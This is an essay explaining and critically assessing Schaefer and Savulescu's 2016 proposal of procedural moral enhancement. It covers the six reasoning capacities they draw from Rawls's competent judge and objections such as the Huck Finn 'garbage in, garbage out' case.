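# Schaefer and Savulescu on procedural moral enhancement

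## What Schaefer and Savulescu propose, and why

Procedural moral enhancement is a proposal for making people better moral judges by improving how they reason, without telling them what to conclude. The philosophers G. Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu set it out in *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (2016), published in *Neuroethics*. They name six capacities that moral reasoning draws on: logical competence, conceptual understanding, empirical competence, openness to revision, empathetic understanding and bias avoidance. They argue that people who improve in these capacities will generally reach the right moral conclusions more often. A teacher working from the proposal would train pupils to notice when two of their moral opinions contradict each other, and would let them decide which one to drop.

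*Procedural moral enhancement* appeared online on 20 April 2016, two weeks after the journal accepted it, and in print (volume 12, issue 1) in 2019. By then Schaefer was at the National University of Singapore and Savulescu was at Oxford, where Schaefer had written a doctoral thesis on the same theme. Much of the case for a procedural approach comes from Schaefer's earlier solo work, which responded to a dispute among philosophers about drugs and morals.

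### The dispute over moral enhancement

Moral enhancement, in the broad sense, is any deliberate attempt to make people morally better. Parents, schools and churches have always done this. The newer dispute is about moral bioenhancement, which uses biomedical methods such as drugs or brain stimulation.

In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) argued against the view that biomedical enhancement is always wrong. Opponents often argued that enhanced people would gain at others' expense, for example by beating them to jobs. That objection is weak when the enhancement improves a person's motives, since other people usually benefit from better motives. Douglas's examples were what he called counter-moral emotions, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse to violent aggression. These are often bad motives in themselves, and they also interfere with good ones. Racial aversion,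 for instance, can bias how someone weighs two people's claims without their noticing. Douglas thought it would probably be permissible for someone to take a pill that weakened such an emotion, if they chose to do so freely and for good reasons.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), the philosopher Ingmar Persson and Savulescu made a much more ambitious claim. They argued that humans can now wipe out life on Earth, that it is easier to harm than to benefit, and that traditional moral education will probably not improve people enough to prevent disaster. So they wanted researchers to look for biomedical ways to strengthen people's disposition to altruism and improve their sense of justice, and they wanted people to use them.

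The bioethicist John Harris became their most persistent critic. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, summarised Harris's objections to altering people's emotions, which were that it would not work very well, would take away their freedom, and might make them morally worse. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, was still asking whether anything could properly count as moral enhancement if it denied people the possibility of choosing to try to be good. Fabrice Jotterand objected that manipulating someone's emotions may change how the person behaves but supplies no norms or values to guide the behaviour. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2017) quote his objection in *Moral Neuroenhancement*, their survey of the field.

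Schaefer and Savulescu think their approach avoids at least the part of this criticism about imposing values on people. They also point out that Harris accepts, in passing, that skills like logic and a grasp of the facts matter to moral judgment.

### Direct and indirect enhancement

The idea of improving people morally without imposing values on them goes back to a distinction in Schaefer's thesis. *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* (Schaefer 2015) developed that distinction into an argument. Direct moral enhancement aims to bring someone's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer takes to be right, for example by instilling the belief that murder is wrong. Indirect moral enhancement aims to make people more likely to arrive at correct beliefs, motives or actions, without the enhancer specifying which ones are correct.

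Whether a moral enhancement counts as direct depends heavily on the enhancer's intention. Suppose someone who wants a more altruistic population teaches people to think clearly, believing that clear thinking produces altruists. Schaefer counts this as direct, because the enhancer chooses kinds of reasoning for the conclusions they lead to and would presumably drop them if they led to other conclusions.

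Schaefer borrows from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) to argue against large-scale direct enhancement. He opposes any programme that would move much of a society towards the enhancer's views, whether by compulsion, subsidy, propaganda or the school curriculum. His argument mostly does not apply to individuals who choose to alter themselves.

Mill's main point is that people can be mistaken. Enhancement is needed only because people make moral mistakes, and the people who design it can make them too. Mill distinguished between relying on an opinion because it has survived every challenge and shielding it so that nobody can challenge it. Schaefer argues that a programme that makes dissenting moral views rarer does the second, even without censorship, because it leaves fewer people who would notice a mistake. Targeting only traits that everybody approves of, like altruism or justice,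 doesn't avoid the problem, because the agreement is shallow. Whoever designs the intervention has to decide what justice consists in, how much altruism morality demands and when violence is justified, and people disagree a great deal on those questions.

Schaefer raises two further objections to direct enhancement that would apply even if the enhancers happened to be right. The first is that working through a moral question has value in itself, and people aren't really doing that if someone else has fixed their conclusions in advance. The second concerns individuality. Mill compared mere conformists to steam engines, and Schaefer worries that direct enhancement replaces a person's own will with the enhancer's.

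Persson and Savulescu could reply that a morally stagnant society is better than one destroyed by nuclear war or environmental collapse. Schaefer answers with Mill's example of Marcus Aurelius, the philosopher-emperor who persecuted the Christians because he believed that Roman society's survival depended on unity of doctrine. Wise people have been confident before that the threat of catastrophe justified uniformity. A society that can no longer correct its moral views may also suffer a later catastrophe that the correction would have prevented.

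This seems to me-too much of a stretch if the threat is really extinction, which ends moral correction as surely as any censor could.

 

Schaefer partly concedes the point, granting that the drawbacks of direct enhancement may not be decisive if humanity's survival depends on it. He adds that anyone still convinced it is needed should at least try to limit those drawbacks.

Earp, Douglas and Savulescu himself are also "not confident" that direct enhancement would undermine reasoning as Schaefer fears. They point out that parents routinely instil values in small children before explaining the reasons, and argue that someone would have to show why a biomedical version is worse. They still prefer the indirect route of strengthening a person's ability to respond flexibly to moral reasons, because simply increasing an emotion like empathy can backfire, as it does in counsellors who burn out.

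Indirect enhancement allows disagreement to continue, because people who reason better may well reject the enhancer's values. However, nobody can fully verify that it has worked. Enhancers who judged the results by their own moral views would be practicing direct enhancement, so they can only check whether the reasoning has improved.

Schaefer rejected the word "procedural" in a footnote to his 2014 Oxford thesis, *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*. He warned that contrasting substantive with procedural enhancement would mislead, since even the indirect enhancer has to assume that certain ways of thinking tend to produce morally better results. Schaefer and Savulescu use the word anyway in their later joint paper, while granting that some minimal substantive commitments remain.

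### What it means to be morally reliable

Schaefer and Savulescu want to raise people's moral reliability, meaning how likely they are to reach the right moral conclusions. Reliability in this sense requires less than moral knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge, or as justified, only if it comes from a reliable process, and they need a demanding account of reliability that Schaefer and Savulescu can do without. A juror who used to get six verdicts in ten right and now gets seven has become more reliable, whether or not she knows that the seventh is right.

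The definition also doesn't presuppose moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Quasi-realists, for instance, still call judgments right and wrong without supposing that the words refer to such facts, and they can talk about reliability too.

Schaefer and Savulescu set three requirements for an account of moral enhancement. It should be procedural, so that it does not rely on contested moral assumptions. It should identify conditions under which people's moral judgments are more reliable. And it should be detailed enough to guide practice, for example when a hospital chooses members for its ethics committee.

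Selecting people who usually give the right answers requires someone who already knows those answers, and often these are the questions the committee or jury is there to settle. It also leads to a regress. Whoever marks the candidates' verdicts must be a reliable judge, so someone has to vouch for the marker, and someone else has to vouch for that person. One could avoid this by using only norms that hardly anyone disputes, such as the wrongness of wanton aggression. Schaefer and Savulescu accept that this might work within those limits, but they expect the most room for progress in the areas where people disagree.

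### The competent judge, from Rawls

They found an account that meets all three demands in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, an early paper by John Rawls (1951), the American political philosopher who later wrote *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. His answer has four steps.

1. Define a class of competent judges by their traits: normal intelligence, knowledge of the world and of the case at hand, reasonableness, and a sympathetic grasp of the interests in conflict.
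2. Select these people's considered judgments. The judge must have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, must have looked into the facts of an actual conflict and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak, and must feel certain. Competent judges must also tend to agree on similar cases. Finally, the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.
3. Find an "explication" of those judgments, meaning a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them consistently to the same verdicts, case by case.
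4. Test whether the principles are justifiable. Besides fitting the considered judgments, they should win competent judges over in open discussion and resolve cases that had been perplexing. They should also sometimes hold their own against a considered judgment, so that on reflection people give up the judgment and keep the principle.

In the second step, Rawls excluded judgments made by consciously applying principles. He wanted to use the judgments as evidence for principles, and a judgment derived from a principle is no independent evidence for it. He kept principles out of the first step for the same reason, writing that "a competent judge must not be defined in terms of what he says". Otherwise, competent judges' agreement with a principle would prove nothing. Rawls also thought that ideologies characteristically tie competence to membership of a race, class or institution, which has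 no known connection with coming to know anything.

Schaefer and Savulescu keep the first step of Rawls's procedure, the description of a competent judge, and leave out the other three. The description helps a court choose jurors, which even a good procedure for arriving at principles does not, and one can accept it without accepting the rest of Rawls's philosophy. Their reason for keeping the description procedural is a little weaker than his. Rawls would have been arguing in a circle if he had defined competent judges by their principles, whereas Schaefer and Savulescu mainly want to avoid taking sides on contested moral questions.

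Schaefer and Savulescu also use Rawls's idea differently than he did. Rawls's judges have each trait "to a certain requisite degree", and he accepted a test that identifies the clear cases and leaves others undecided. Someone who wants to improve people, or to choose between two candidates, needs to know whether one person is more reliable than another, and Schaefer and Savulescu say that this relative claim is all they need. They are dissatisfied that Rawls never explained how to measure traits such as sympathetic understanding.

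### Limits and intended uses

Schaefer and Savulescu claim that improving the six capacities generally makes correct moral judgment more likely. Unlike Rawls, who described his traits as necessary conditions for reasonably expecting someone to come to know something, they don't claim that the capacities are necessary for moral reliability, or that they are sufficient. Someone could have all six and still judge badly, or have none and judge well. Even their more modest claim is open to dispute, most obviously because someone who reasons well from bad moral premises may reach worse conclusions.

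Schaefer and Savulescu also leave out weakness of will, the failure to do what one believes one should. Schaefer's 2015 article treated reducing it as a main form of indirect enhancement, alongside improving reasoning. The joint paper is about judgments, and weakness of will mostly arises after a person has judged correctly. They accept that work on it could be a useful supplement. Even if their proposal succeeded completely, it would help people know more often what they ought to do but would not by itself get them to do it.

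The most immediate use is in schools, which already teach a good deal of factual knowledge. Schaefer and Savulescu suggest adding more logic, more training in recognising bias, and perhaps training in empathy. They also suggest adding their criteria to those already used to select jurors, judges, ethics committee members and even politicians. Lawyers already question potential jurors about bias, and a court might also consider empathy, which could help jurors assess whether a witness is sincere. Schaefer and Savulescu recommend no particular test or training method, because whether one works is an empirical question. Their companion article, *Better Minds, Better Morals* (2017), presents the same approach as a practical guide to judgment in personal and professional life.

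Schaefer and Savulescu think biomedical means could, at least in principle, strengthen many of the capacities, though only after much more research. Their proposal is therefore a possible form of moral bioenhancement itself, but it would act on deliberation, unlike Douglas's pill, which would act on motives.

Savulescu co-wrote the paper even though Schaefer, in a 2015 article, had singled out Savulescu's work with Persson as an example of the large-scale direct enhancement he opposed. The joint paper does not repeat this criticism. In a footnote, Schaefer and Savulescu say their suggestions are compatible with Persson and Savulescu's position, and they stay neutral on whether scientists should also pursue non-procedural bioenhancement.

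The two projects fit together reasonably well. Three months after the joint paper appeared, Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, replied to Harris that enhancing sympathy means making people capable of feeling more of it in response to reasons. They wrote that sympathy alone leads us astray because we feel it for the suffering in front of us and neglect suffering far away, so moral action needs sound judgment as well as the motivation to follow it. Procedural enhancement would supply the judgment. Savulescu's two co-authors appear to disagree about whether anyone should use drugs to supply the motivation.

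## The six capacities of a reliable moral judge

Schaefer and Savulescu build their list by going through Rawls's description of the competent judge trait by trait. They keep a trait only if they can explain how having more of it would change the way someone reaches a moral view. The final list has six capacities. Schaefer's thesis, two years earlier, listed five and did not include empathy.

### Logic and concepts

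The first trait Rawls listed was intelligence, by which he meant whatever intelligence tests measure. Schaefer and Savulescu find this unhelpful because skill with numbers is a large part of those tests and has no obvious bearing on most moral questions. They acknowledge studies linking intelligence to altruism, but these show only a correlation, and altruism is just one part of morality.

What they keep is logical competence. This is the ability to draw valid inferences, to notice contradictions in one's own beliefs and other people's, and to state an argument so that both sides can see what they actually disagree about. It should make people more reliable because the correct moral judgments, whatever they are, ought to be consistent with one another. Anyone whose moral views contradict each other is therefore wrong about something. Their example is a person who believes all of the following:

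- Every corrupt politician should be punished, however mild the corruption.
- My favourite politician is mildly corrupt.
- My favourite politician should not be punished for something so mild, given all the good she does.

The first two beliefs imply that the favourite should be punished, which the last one denies. A voter could hold all three for years without noticing the conflict. Once she notices, she has to give one up, but logic doesn't determine which. She could soften her rule about corruption or accept the punishment. She could also decide that her favourite was never corrupt, which is probably the most tempting choice and would make her beliefs just as consistent.

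Schaefer's thesis also describes using logic to work out what one's existing views imply about a new situation. Used this way, logic adds new moral beliefs, whereas in the politician case it only corrects existing ones.

A few philosophers, called dialetheists, think that some contradictions are true. They might object that requiring consistency isn't neutral. Schaefer and Savulescu answer that the requirement is neutral on moral questions, which is the only neutrality they seek, and that dialetheists also want people to reason well.

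Schaefer and Savulescu add conceptual understanding, which Rawls did not list separately. It means clearly grasping a moral idea's content, strength and scope, and being able to explain the idea to others. For the idea that killing is wrong, the content includes what killing is, the scope is the range of cases the idea applies to (withdrawing life support, perhaps), and the strength is how much it would take to outweigh it. People who are vague about these things will draw conclusions that don't follow from what they believe on reflection. They may also misunderstand others in an argument and, as Schaefer warned in the thesis, change their own views for no good reason.

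Schaefer and Savulescu argue that an assessor can grade a person's understanding of justice without already having a theory of justice. The assessor should look at general abilities, such as attention to detail and skill in clarifying abstract ideas, and leave people to decide for themselves what justice requires. This keeps the capacity neutral, but it also limits what the capacity can achieve, because someone can have a perfectly clear idea of justice that is wrong.

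### Empirical competence

Rawls's second trait, knowledge of the world and of the case, needs little change. Schaefer and Savulescu drop only his reference to what the average person knows, and call it empirical competence. They illustrate it with a short argument:

1. Senator Barney accepts bribes.
2. Anyone who accepts bribes should be punished.
3. Therefore, Senator Barney should be punished.

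The argument is valid, so anyone who already accepts the rule about bribes only has to determine whether Barney took any. To answer that factual question, they have to ask whether the witness is reliable, whether the payment was really a bribe, and what the person who paid got in return. If the rule is sound, people who are good at answering such questions will more often be right about whether Barney deserves punishment.

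The paper identifies two components of empirical competence. One is long-term memory, such as a witness's memory of what they saw Barney do. Long-term memory is easy to test, and researchers have already studied many ways to improve it. The other is broad knowledge, from physics to history, because nobody can predict which facts a moral question will depend on.

Schaefer's thesis has a full paragraph on the ability to recognise experts, which the joint paper mentions only in a footnote. This seems a pity, since most people's views on issues like climate policy depend on whom they believe and hardly at all on anything they could check. Schaefer, borrowing from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, suggests that laypeople can look at experts' track records, watch for deception and bias, follow the competing arguments as far as they are able, and see whether most experts agree.

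### Openness to revision

The voter who discovers that she believes a politician both should and shouldn't be punished could keep both beliefs, even though she can't act on both. Openness to revision is the willingness to address such contradictions. People who have it accept surprising implications of their views, attend to the reasons for and against them, and change their minds after careful reflection.

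Openness is a motive, whereas most of the other capacities are skills. A lack of openness affects the judgment itself, unlike weakness of will, which Schaefer and Savulescu leave out of their account. A weak-willed person might readily admit to having been wrong about eating meat and carry on eating it, while someone who keeps every resolution might never reconsider any of them.

In Schaefer's thesis, openness was part of a broader capacity called critical analysis, which also included creativity, such as thinking up objections nobody has raised. Schaefer and Savulescu drop creativity from the list in their joint paper, though they suggest in a footnote that imagination might belong under empirical competence.

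Schaefer and Savulescu grant that more openness isn't always better, since people who constantly change their views are hard for others to rely on and may lose their sense of who they are. They mainly ask that a person revise a view when that person recognises a criticism of it as devastating. This is hard to dispute. Only someone whose moral views could not be improved would have an excuse for refusing, and such a person would be unlikely to face a devastating criticism.

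It is also a rather weak requirement, because dogmatic people seldom find a criticism devastating. In another footnote, Schaefer and Savulescu say that openness might include seeking out opposing views. That version would do more to make people reliable.

### Empathetic understanding

Schaefer and Savulescu replace Rawls's sympathy with empathy, relying on a distinction from the psychologist Lauren Wispé. Sympathy includes a wish to relieve someone's suffering, while empathy means appreciating what that person's experience is like. A programme to make people more sympathetic would presuppose the moral claim that we ought to relieve suffering, though few people would object to that claim.

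Schaefer and Savulescu use the example of torture. Undergoing torture would give someone special insight into the harm it does, and Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, expected competent judges to have direct experience of what they were judging. But it would be unreasonable to ask that of everyone who debates torture, so Schaefer and Savulescu adopt Rawls's weaker standard of "imaginative appraisal", which they take to mean seriously putting oneself in another person's place. People who can do this will weigh the harm of torture more accurately against the terrorist attacks it might prevent. This ability also helps those who want an absolute ban, since they need to explain what makes torture so bad that no benefit could justify it.

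Empathy therefore works much as empirical competence does. It supplies facts about what other people are going through, but not concern for them. A skilled torturer may understand a victim's terror very well and use it. Schaefer and Savulescu can accept this, since they claim only that empathy makes a judge better informed, but it shows how much they gave up by leaving out sympathy.

Rawls wanted judges to respond to other people's feelings as they would to their own. Schaefer and Savulescu think this goes too far, because people differ in how they experience things like pain or racial slurs. They give the example of a man who thinks homosexuality is immoral. If he imagines himself gay but keeps his own values, he may conclude that he would deserve any discrimination he faced, and so learn nothing about the harm it does to others. To understand that harm, he needs to imagine having different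 values as well.

### Bias avoidance

Rawls's rule did have a sensible purpose, to stop judges from favouring themselves. Schaefer and Savulescu turn this purpose into a separate capacity and widen it. Rawls warned mainly against self-interest, whereas their definition of bias, called the relevance definition here, covers counting any factor in a moral judgment that is irrelevant to it, as racists do with race.

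Schaefer and Savulescu argue that avoiding bias makes people more reliable because, when irrelevant factors drop out, relevant ones make up a larger share of the rest, and relevant factors are more likely to lead to the right answer. This holds only when other things are equal. Suppose a magistrate is lenient with defendants from her home town and harsh with defendants who have tattoos. For a tattooed defendant from her town, the two biases may roughly cancel out, and correcting just one of them would make the sentence less fair. Such cases don't refute Schaefer and Savulescu's claim, since it describes only a general tendency.

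The word "relevant" raises a bigger problem, because which factors are relevant to a moral judgment is itself a moral question. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that assumptions about relevance are "second-order", meaning that they concern what may count as a reason and leave the verdict open. They add that in many cases, such as race, hardly anyone will object.

The point about agreement is the better of the two. Excluding a factor often leaves the verdict open, but not when the verdict depends on that factor alone. Someone who accepts that race is irrelevant to the right to vote must also reject a law that lets only white people vote.

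For readers who still find this too partisan, Schaefer and Savulescu offer an alternative definition, on which people are biased when they count factors that are irrelevant "by one's own lights". Bias is then a conflict between the standards people accept and the judgments they make. An employer is biased in this sense if she believes that race should play no part in hiring but prefers white applicants to others with the same qualifications. A trainer can point this out to her without teaching her any moral view she doesn't already hold.

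#### The convinced racist

The two definitions give different results for a man who sincerely believes that white people are morally superior. He is biased under the relevance definition, but the enhancer can call him biased only by asserting that race is irrelevant, and removing the bias would mean changing his moral belief. By Schaefer's own distinction, this looks like direct enhancement, which the joint proposal was supposed to avoid.

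On the own-lights definition, a sincere racist is not biased, because he applies his own standards faithfully. Schaefer and Savulescu admit that people don't normally use the word "biased" this way. They reply that such racists are now relatively rare, and that most racism today is unintentional and occurs in people who think racism is wrong. They cite no evidence for this, and it can't be true of every time and place. In a society where most people sincerely believed in a racial hierarchy, like the slave-owning South of *Huckleberry Finn*, very little racism would count as bias on this definition.

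Schaefer and Savulescu also suggest that the other capacities could still help. The racist may be mistaken about the facts or confused about what race is, or he may not have thought hard enough about fairness and equality. That seems right, though the other capacities would help only if his racism rests on a mistake of this kind.

#### Favouring one's co-nationals

People disagree much more about whether putting one's compatriots first is a bias or a fair priority. An enhancer who uses the relevance definition has to settle that dispute and then train people in one side's answer.

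The own-lights definition avoids this, but it treats people differently for doing the same thing. Under this definition, a woman who believes that nationality shouldn't matter but gives only to flood victims in her own country is biased, while her neighbour, who gives to the same appeal because he thinks compatriots come first, is not. Schaefer and Savulescu concede that the definition only partly accounts for such controversial cases.

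#### Which definition to use

The joint paper reverses the position in Schaefer's thesis, which accepted only the own-lights definition of bias. Schaefer reached that definition by narrowing a suggestion from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who described bias as the uneven application of standards. Taken literally, Nozick's description would make every inconsistency a bias.

In his thesis, Schaefer also argued against defining bias as actual error, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein did when he called it "error in a predictable direction". If utilitarianism is false, utilitarians make predictable errors, so on Sunstein's definition they are biased simply for holding their theory. Schaefer thought this counted the same mistake twice. He also noticed that people accused of racism usually deny being racist rather than defend racism, so the accusation seems to appeal to a standard that both sides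 accept.

The joint paper puts the relevance definition first and keeps the own-lights definition as a fallback, but it doesn't answer these objections, and at least one of them still seems to apply. Someone might think that a sadist's pleasure counts in favour of an act of cruelty. If he is wrong, he is counting an irrelevant factor, but it is strange to call him biased when he just has a bad moral theory.

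For training people, the own-lights definition is the better choice. It fits well with the methods Schaefer and Savulescu suggest, which include making people's own standards more vivid to them, pointing out when they break those standards, and sensitising people to other races if they already think racism is a problem.

When choosing jurors, however, a court would want to exclude the convinced racist, even if he is true to his own standards. He counts as biased only under the relevance definition.

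Schaefer and Savulescu expect the choice to make little practical difference, because people do not endorse many of their biases. This is plausible for framing effects, since almost nobody thinks the wording of a question should change the answer, but much less plausible for national loyalty, which many people endorse.

### Whether the list is procedural

Schaefer and Savulescu concede that empirical competence is arguably not procedural, since it concerns the content of particular judgments and not the process of reaching them. They keep it because it brings in no contested moral claims. Whether Barney took money, for example, is a question of fact. The relevance definition of bias is a more serious exception because it brings in moral claims. The philosopher Francisco Lara, in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), says the criteria presuppose no substantive principles,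 but for bias avoidance this is true only on the own-lights definition.

Schaefer and Savulescu also argue that people with very different moral theories could accept the list. They see some overlap with Aristotle and Hume, and they point out that Joseph Raz, who rejected Rawls's later method, still accepted the importance of logic and of avoiding bias. Some feminist philosophers have criticised the emphasis on rationality as specifically masculine, and Schaefer and Savulescu reply briefly that their list also includes empathy. Wide acceptance would help if schools and courts were to use the list, but it wouldn't make the list neutral, because agreement doesn't stop a claim from being a moral one.

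The philosopher Norbert Paulo (2018) objects to the word "procedural" because a procedure is a sequence of steps, whereas the six capacities are traits of a person. He proposes the name "moral-epistemic enhancement" instead.

Paulo is right about the ordinary meaning of the word. Schaefer and Savulescu do say that the capacities work together. For example, knowledge of the facts supplies the premises of an argument, and openness lets the person accept its conclusion. But they don't prescribe an order. Their practical guide, *Better Minds, Better Morals* (Schaefer and Savulescu 2017), doesn't either, judging by their summary of it. It expands the list to fourteen factors in four groups (cognitive, self-management, motivational and interpersonal) and calls them "dimensions of thought".

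Schaefer and Savulescu use "procedural" as the opposite of "substantive", as do other writers. *Making psychiatry moral again*, a 2022 article on whether psychiatrists should help patients develop morally, calls it substantive to shape the content of a patient's moral beliefs, and procedural to help patients express a morality of their own. In one of its examples, a father thinks his violent outbursts don't matter. His therapist starts from the man's belief that his own father treated him badly, and helps him see how it applies to the way he treats his son, rather than challenging him directly.

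The case for the six capacities doesn't depend on the word "procedural", but the word can mislead. If readers take it to mean a series of steps, they will expect a method that they could follow and someone else could check, which Schaefer and Savulescu don't offer. If they take it to mean "not substantive", they will expect neutrality, which the list only partly achieves.

Paulo's name avoids both misunderstandings and makes clear that the aim is better moral judgment. But it could also cover drilling people in the right answers, which the proposal rules out.

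## Whether better reasoning leads to better moral judgments

Someone could accept the list of capacities and still doubt that improving them makes moral judgments better. A person who reasons well from false moral premises may end up further from the truth than one who reasons badly from them. Schaefer and Savulescu call this the "garbage in, garbage out" objection and illustrate it with a scene from *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*.

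### Huck Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy from Missouri, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is running away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck starts to feel guilty about helping to take the property of a woman who never did him any harm. Jim then says he will buy his wife and children out of slavery, or steal the children if he can't buy them, which horrifies Huck. He sets off in the canoe to report Jim, but loses his resolve when Jim calls him the only friend he has left. When two slave-hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says white.

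Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, read this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, meaning principles that Huck sincerely accepts but that Bennett expected his readers to reject. Bennett's main observation was that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck has only a feeling against it, and he never thinks that friendship gives Jim a claim on him. He protects Jim out of what he takes to be weakness. Some philosophers dispute this reading of the novel, but the objection requires only that a boy like the one Bennett describes could exist.

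If Huck reasoned better, he might appreciate the strength of what he took to be good reasons, set aside his friendship with Jim as a bias, and turn him in. Defining bias by a person's own standards makes the problem worse. By Huck's standards, affection for a slave presumably shouldn't count against an owner's rights, so a trainer who helped him live up to those standards would be helping him betray Jim.

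Huck acted well because he failed to follow his principles. Bennett also gave the example of Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps and killed millions by following his. Himmler told his generals that they had carried out mass murder and remained "decent fellows". Bennett thought that Himmler did feel some sympathy for his victims and overrode it on principle.

Schaefer and Savulescu see two worries in cases like Huck's. One is that people with better logic will draw more bad conclusions from a false premise, such as the acceptability of slavery, without correcting it. The other is that people who do notice a conflict in their views may give up the true belief and keep the false one.

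### Whether the other capacities would correct Huck

Schaefer and Savulescu concede that logical consistency alone may do badly here, and rely on the other capacities to correct the premises.

Empirical competence would help if Huck accepts slavery because he believes that black people are naturally inferior or suited to it, since those beliefs are false. In Bennett's account, though, Huck reasons mostly about property, so learning more about race might not change his mind. Conceptual understanding seems more likely to help. Bennett remarks that Huck never comes close to thinking that, since nobody can own a person, helping Jim isn't theft. Someone with a clearer idea of theft would at least ask what can be stolen, although the answer depends on a moral claim.

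Schaefer and Savulescu admit that openness could have either effect. It might make Huck more willing to give up his sympathy, but also more willing to give up his society's morality, about which he already seems ambivalent. Bennett thought Huck's real mistake was failing to see that he could revise his principles. After lying to the slave-hunters, Huck decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and to do whatever comes handiest. That will turn out well for a boy with such kind feelings, but Bennett thought most people need principles for the times when their feelings fail them.

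Bennett advised keeping one's principles and checking them against one's sympathies. He described how the poet Wilfred Owen went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist because of what he saw. But sympathy shouldn't always override principle. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor may have to hand the child over anyway.

This advice is close to what Schaefer and Savulescu mean by openness, but Bennett uses sympathy to correct moral principles, and they left sympathy off their list. They rely on empathetic understanding, which would help Huck understand more fully what Jim would suffer as a slave. That would probably be enough for Huck, because he already cares about Jim. A boy with the same principles who didn't care about Jim could understand all of this and still report him.

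Avoiding bias could rid Huck of the racial prejudice behind his morality. But if he endorses that prejudice, he is in the same position as the convinced racist, and correcting him is no longer purely procedural.

### When removing a contradiction helps

Schaefer and Savulescu also argue that Huck-like cases are a serious problem only if one is especially pessimistic about moral decision-making. Even if people who find a contradiction are as likely to correct it in the wrong direction as in the right one, they have still got rid of a set of opinions that could not all be true. Schaefer and Savulescu say that these people are "in that sense" more reliable.

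A simple example, not from their paper, helps show how much this achieves. Ann holds two moral beliefs, A and B, and exactly one is true. She notices the conflict, drops one belief and accepts its denial. Let *q* be the probability that she drops the false one. If she does, the belief she kept and the denial she accepted are both true. If she drops the true one, both are false.

| | Before | After | After, if *q* = 0.5 |
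|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of her beliefs that are true | 50% | *q* | 50% |
| Chance that both are true | 0 | *q* | 50% |
| Chance that both are false | 0 | 1 − *q* | 50% |

On the neutral assumption, Ann's average accuracy doesn't change. She was certain to be half right, and now she has an even chance of being completely right or completely wrong. Schaefer and Savulescu are correct that she no longer holds a combination of views that must contain a mistake. But they define reliability as the likelihood of reaching the right conclusions, and in that sense she is no more reliable than before. She may be worse off if being completely wrong does much more harm than being half right.

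If two contradictory beliefs are both false, removing the contradiction improves accuracy whichever belief is dropped. Suppose Ann believes that a thief should hang and also that he should go to prison for life instead, and both punishments are far too harsh. Whichever belief she drops, she replaces it with a true one, such as that he shouldn't hang. But when one of the two beliefs is true, removing the contradiction raises her average accuracy only if *q* is above 0.5.

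Schaefer and Savulescu ask why people would systematically choose wrongly. They say that if the cause is bias, their list of capacities to enhance already includes avoiding it. They also consider error theory, the view that positive moral claims are generally false. They see no reason why even an error theorist should expect people to favour positive claims over negative ones when the two conflict. They conclude that without a sound basis for the pessimism, the objection "need not be taken seriously".

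Bennett's example of Huck Finn suggests a reason for pessimism. People who grow up in a society with bad principles learn arguments for those principles, and may have only uneasy feelings against them. If they learn to keep whichever belief has better arguments, they will tend to drop the right one, and it's not obvious that this is a bias. The argument also needs *q* to be above 0.5, and the absence of reasons for pessimism only gets it to 0.5. The best candidates for raising it further are the other capacities, especially empathy and knowledge of the facts, so this reply depends on the previous one.

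It also assumes that people care enough to correct themselves, which takes openness.

### How many moral errors come from bad reasoning

A critic might accept all this but say that the gains will be small, because most moral errors come from bad values. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that nobody knows what share of errors come from bad values, and that even deep values can be incoherent or ill-informed. They also think that many moral disputes are about facts and consistency. People who argue about racism and sexism today mostly agree that both are bad, but disagree about how common they are and how much harm they do. Accusations of hypocrisy, which are common in politics, are complaints about inconsistency.

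This seems right about many disputes, but the number of disputes is a poor measure of the number of errors, because people don't argue about a moral mistake they all share. Bennett points out that in Huck's part of Missouri, people saw slave-owning as just one kind of ownership and nobody examined it critically, so a survey of moral disputes there would have missed the worst error.

### When perspective-taking backfires

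Paulo (2018) argues in *Moral-Epistemic Enhancement* that nearly all ethicists could agree to enhance perspective-taking, the ability to see a situation as someone else does. But one can imagine a man who becomes more racist as he gets better at perspective-taking, logic and conceptual clarity.

This could happen if he practised mainly on neighbours who share his resentments and applied their views more consistently than they do. Paulo also counts two exercises as perspective-taking: imagining how another person feels, and imagining how one would feel in that person's position. The second could fail with him for the reason Schaefer and Savulescu gave in the case of the man who disapproves of homosexuality. If the resentful man imagines being black but keeps his own opinions, he may learn very little.

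Paulo accepts that some capacities can do harm, but expects a person's other capacities to counter them, so that enhancement leads to better decisions in most cases, and perhaps almost all. He also defends perspective-taking because it can add to a person's understanding of the situation even when the final decision is bad. He concedes that enhanced people won't always decide better than unenhanced ones, who may follow a gut feeling that happens to be right, as Huck did.

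This is plausible if people improve in all the capacities together. The imagined racist has improved in only some of them, and he may not have learned more about the people he despises or become more willing to change his mind. This matters for schools, where a logic course is probably much easier to add than training in openness or empathy.

### Order and wording effects in philosophers

Schaefer and Savulescu write that their proposal could be described as an attempt to make people better philosophers. They have "some confidence" that philosophical approaches to moral problems are more reliable than unreflective ones, though they don't think philosophers are better people than anyone else.

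The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgments usually come from quick emotional reactions, and that people reason afterwards to justify them. If so, better reasoning might produce better justifications rather than better judgments. Schaefer and Savulescu answer in a footnote that even Haidt allows reasoning some influence on judgment, especially when people reason with others.

Experiments could help, but a researcher who marks moral answers as right or wrong has to assume a moral view. One way to avoid this is to vary something that almost everybody considers irrelevant, such as the order of the questions, and see whether the answers change.

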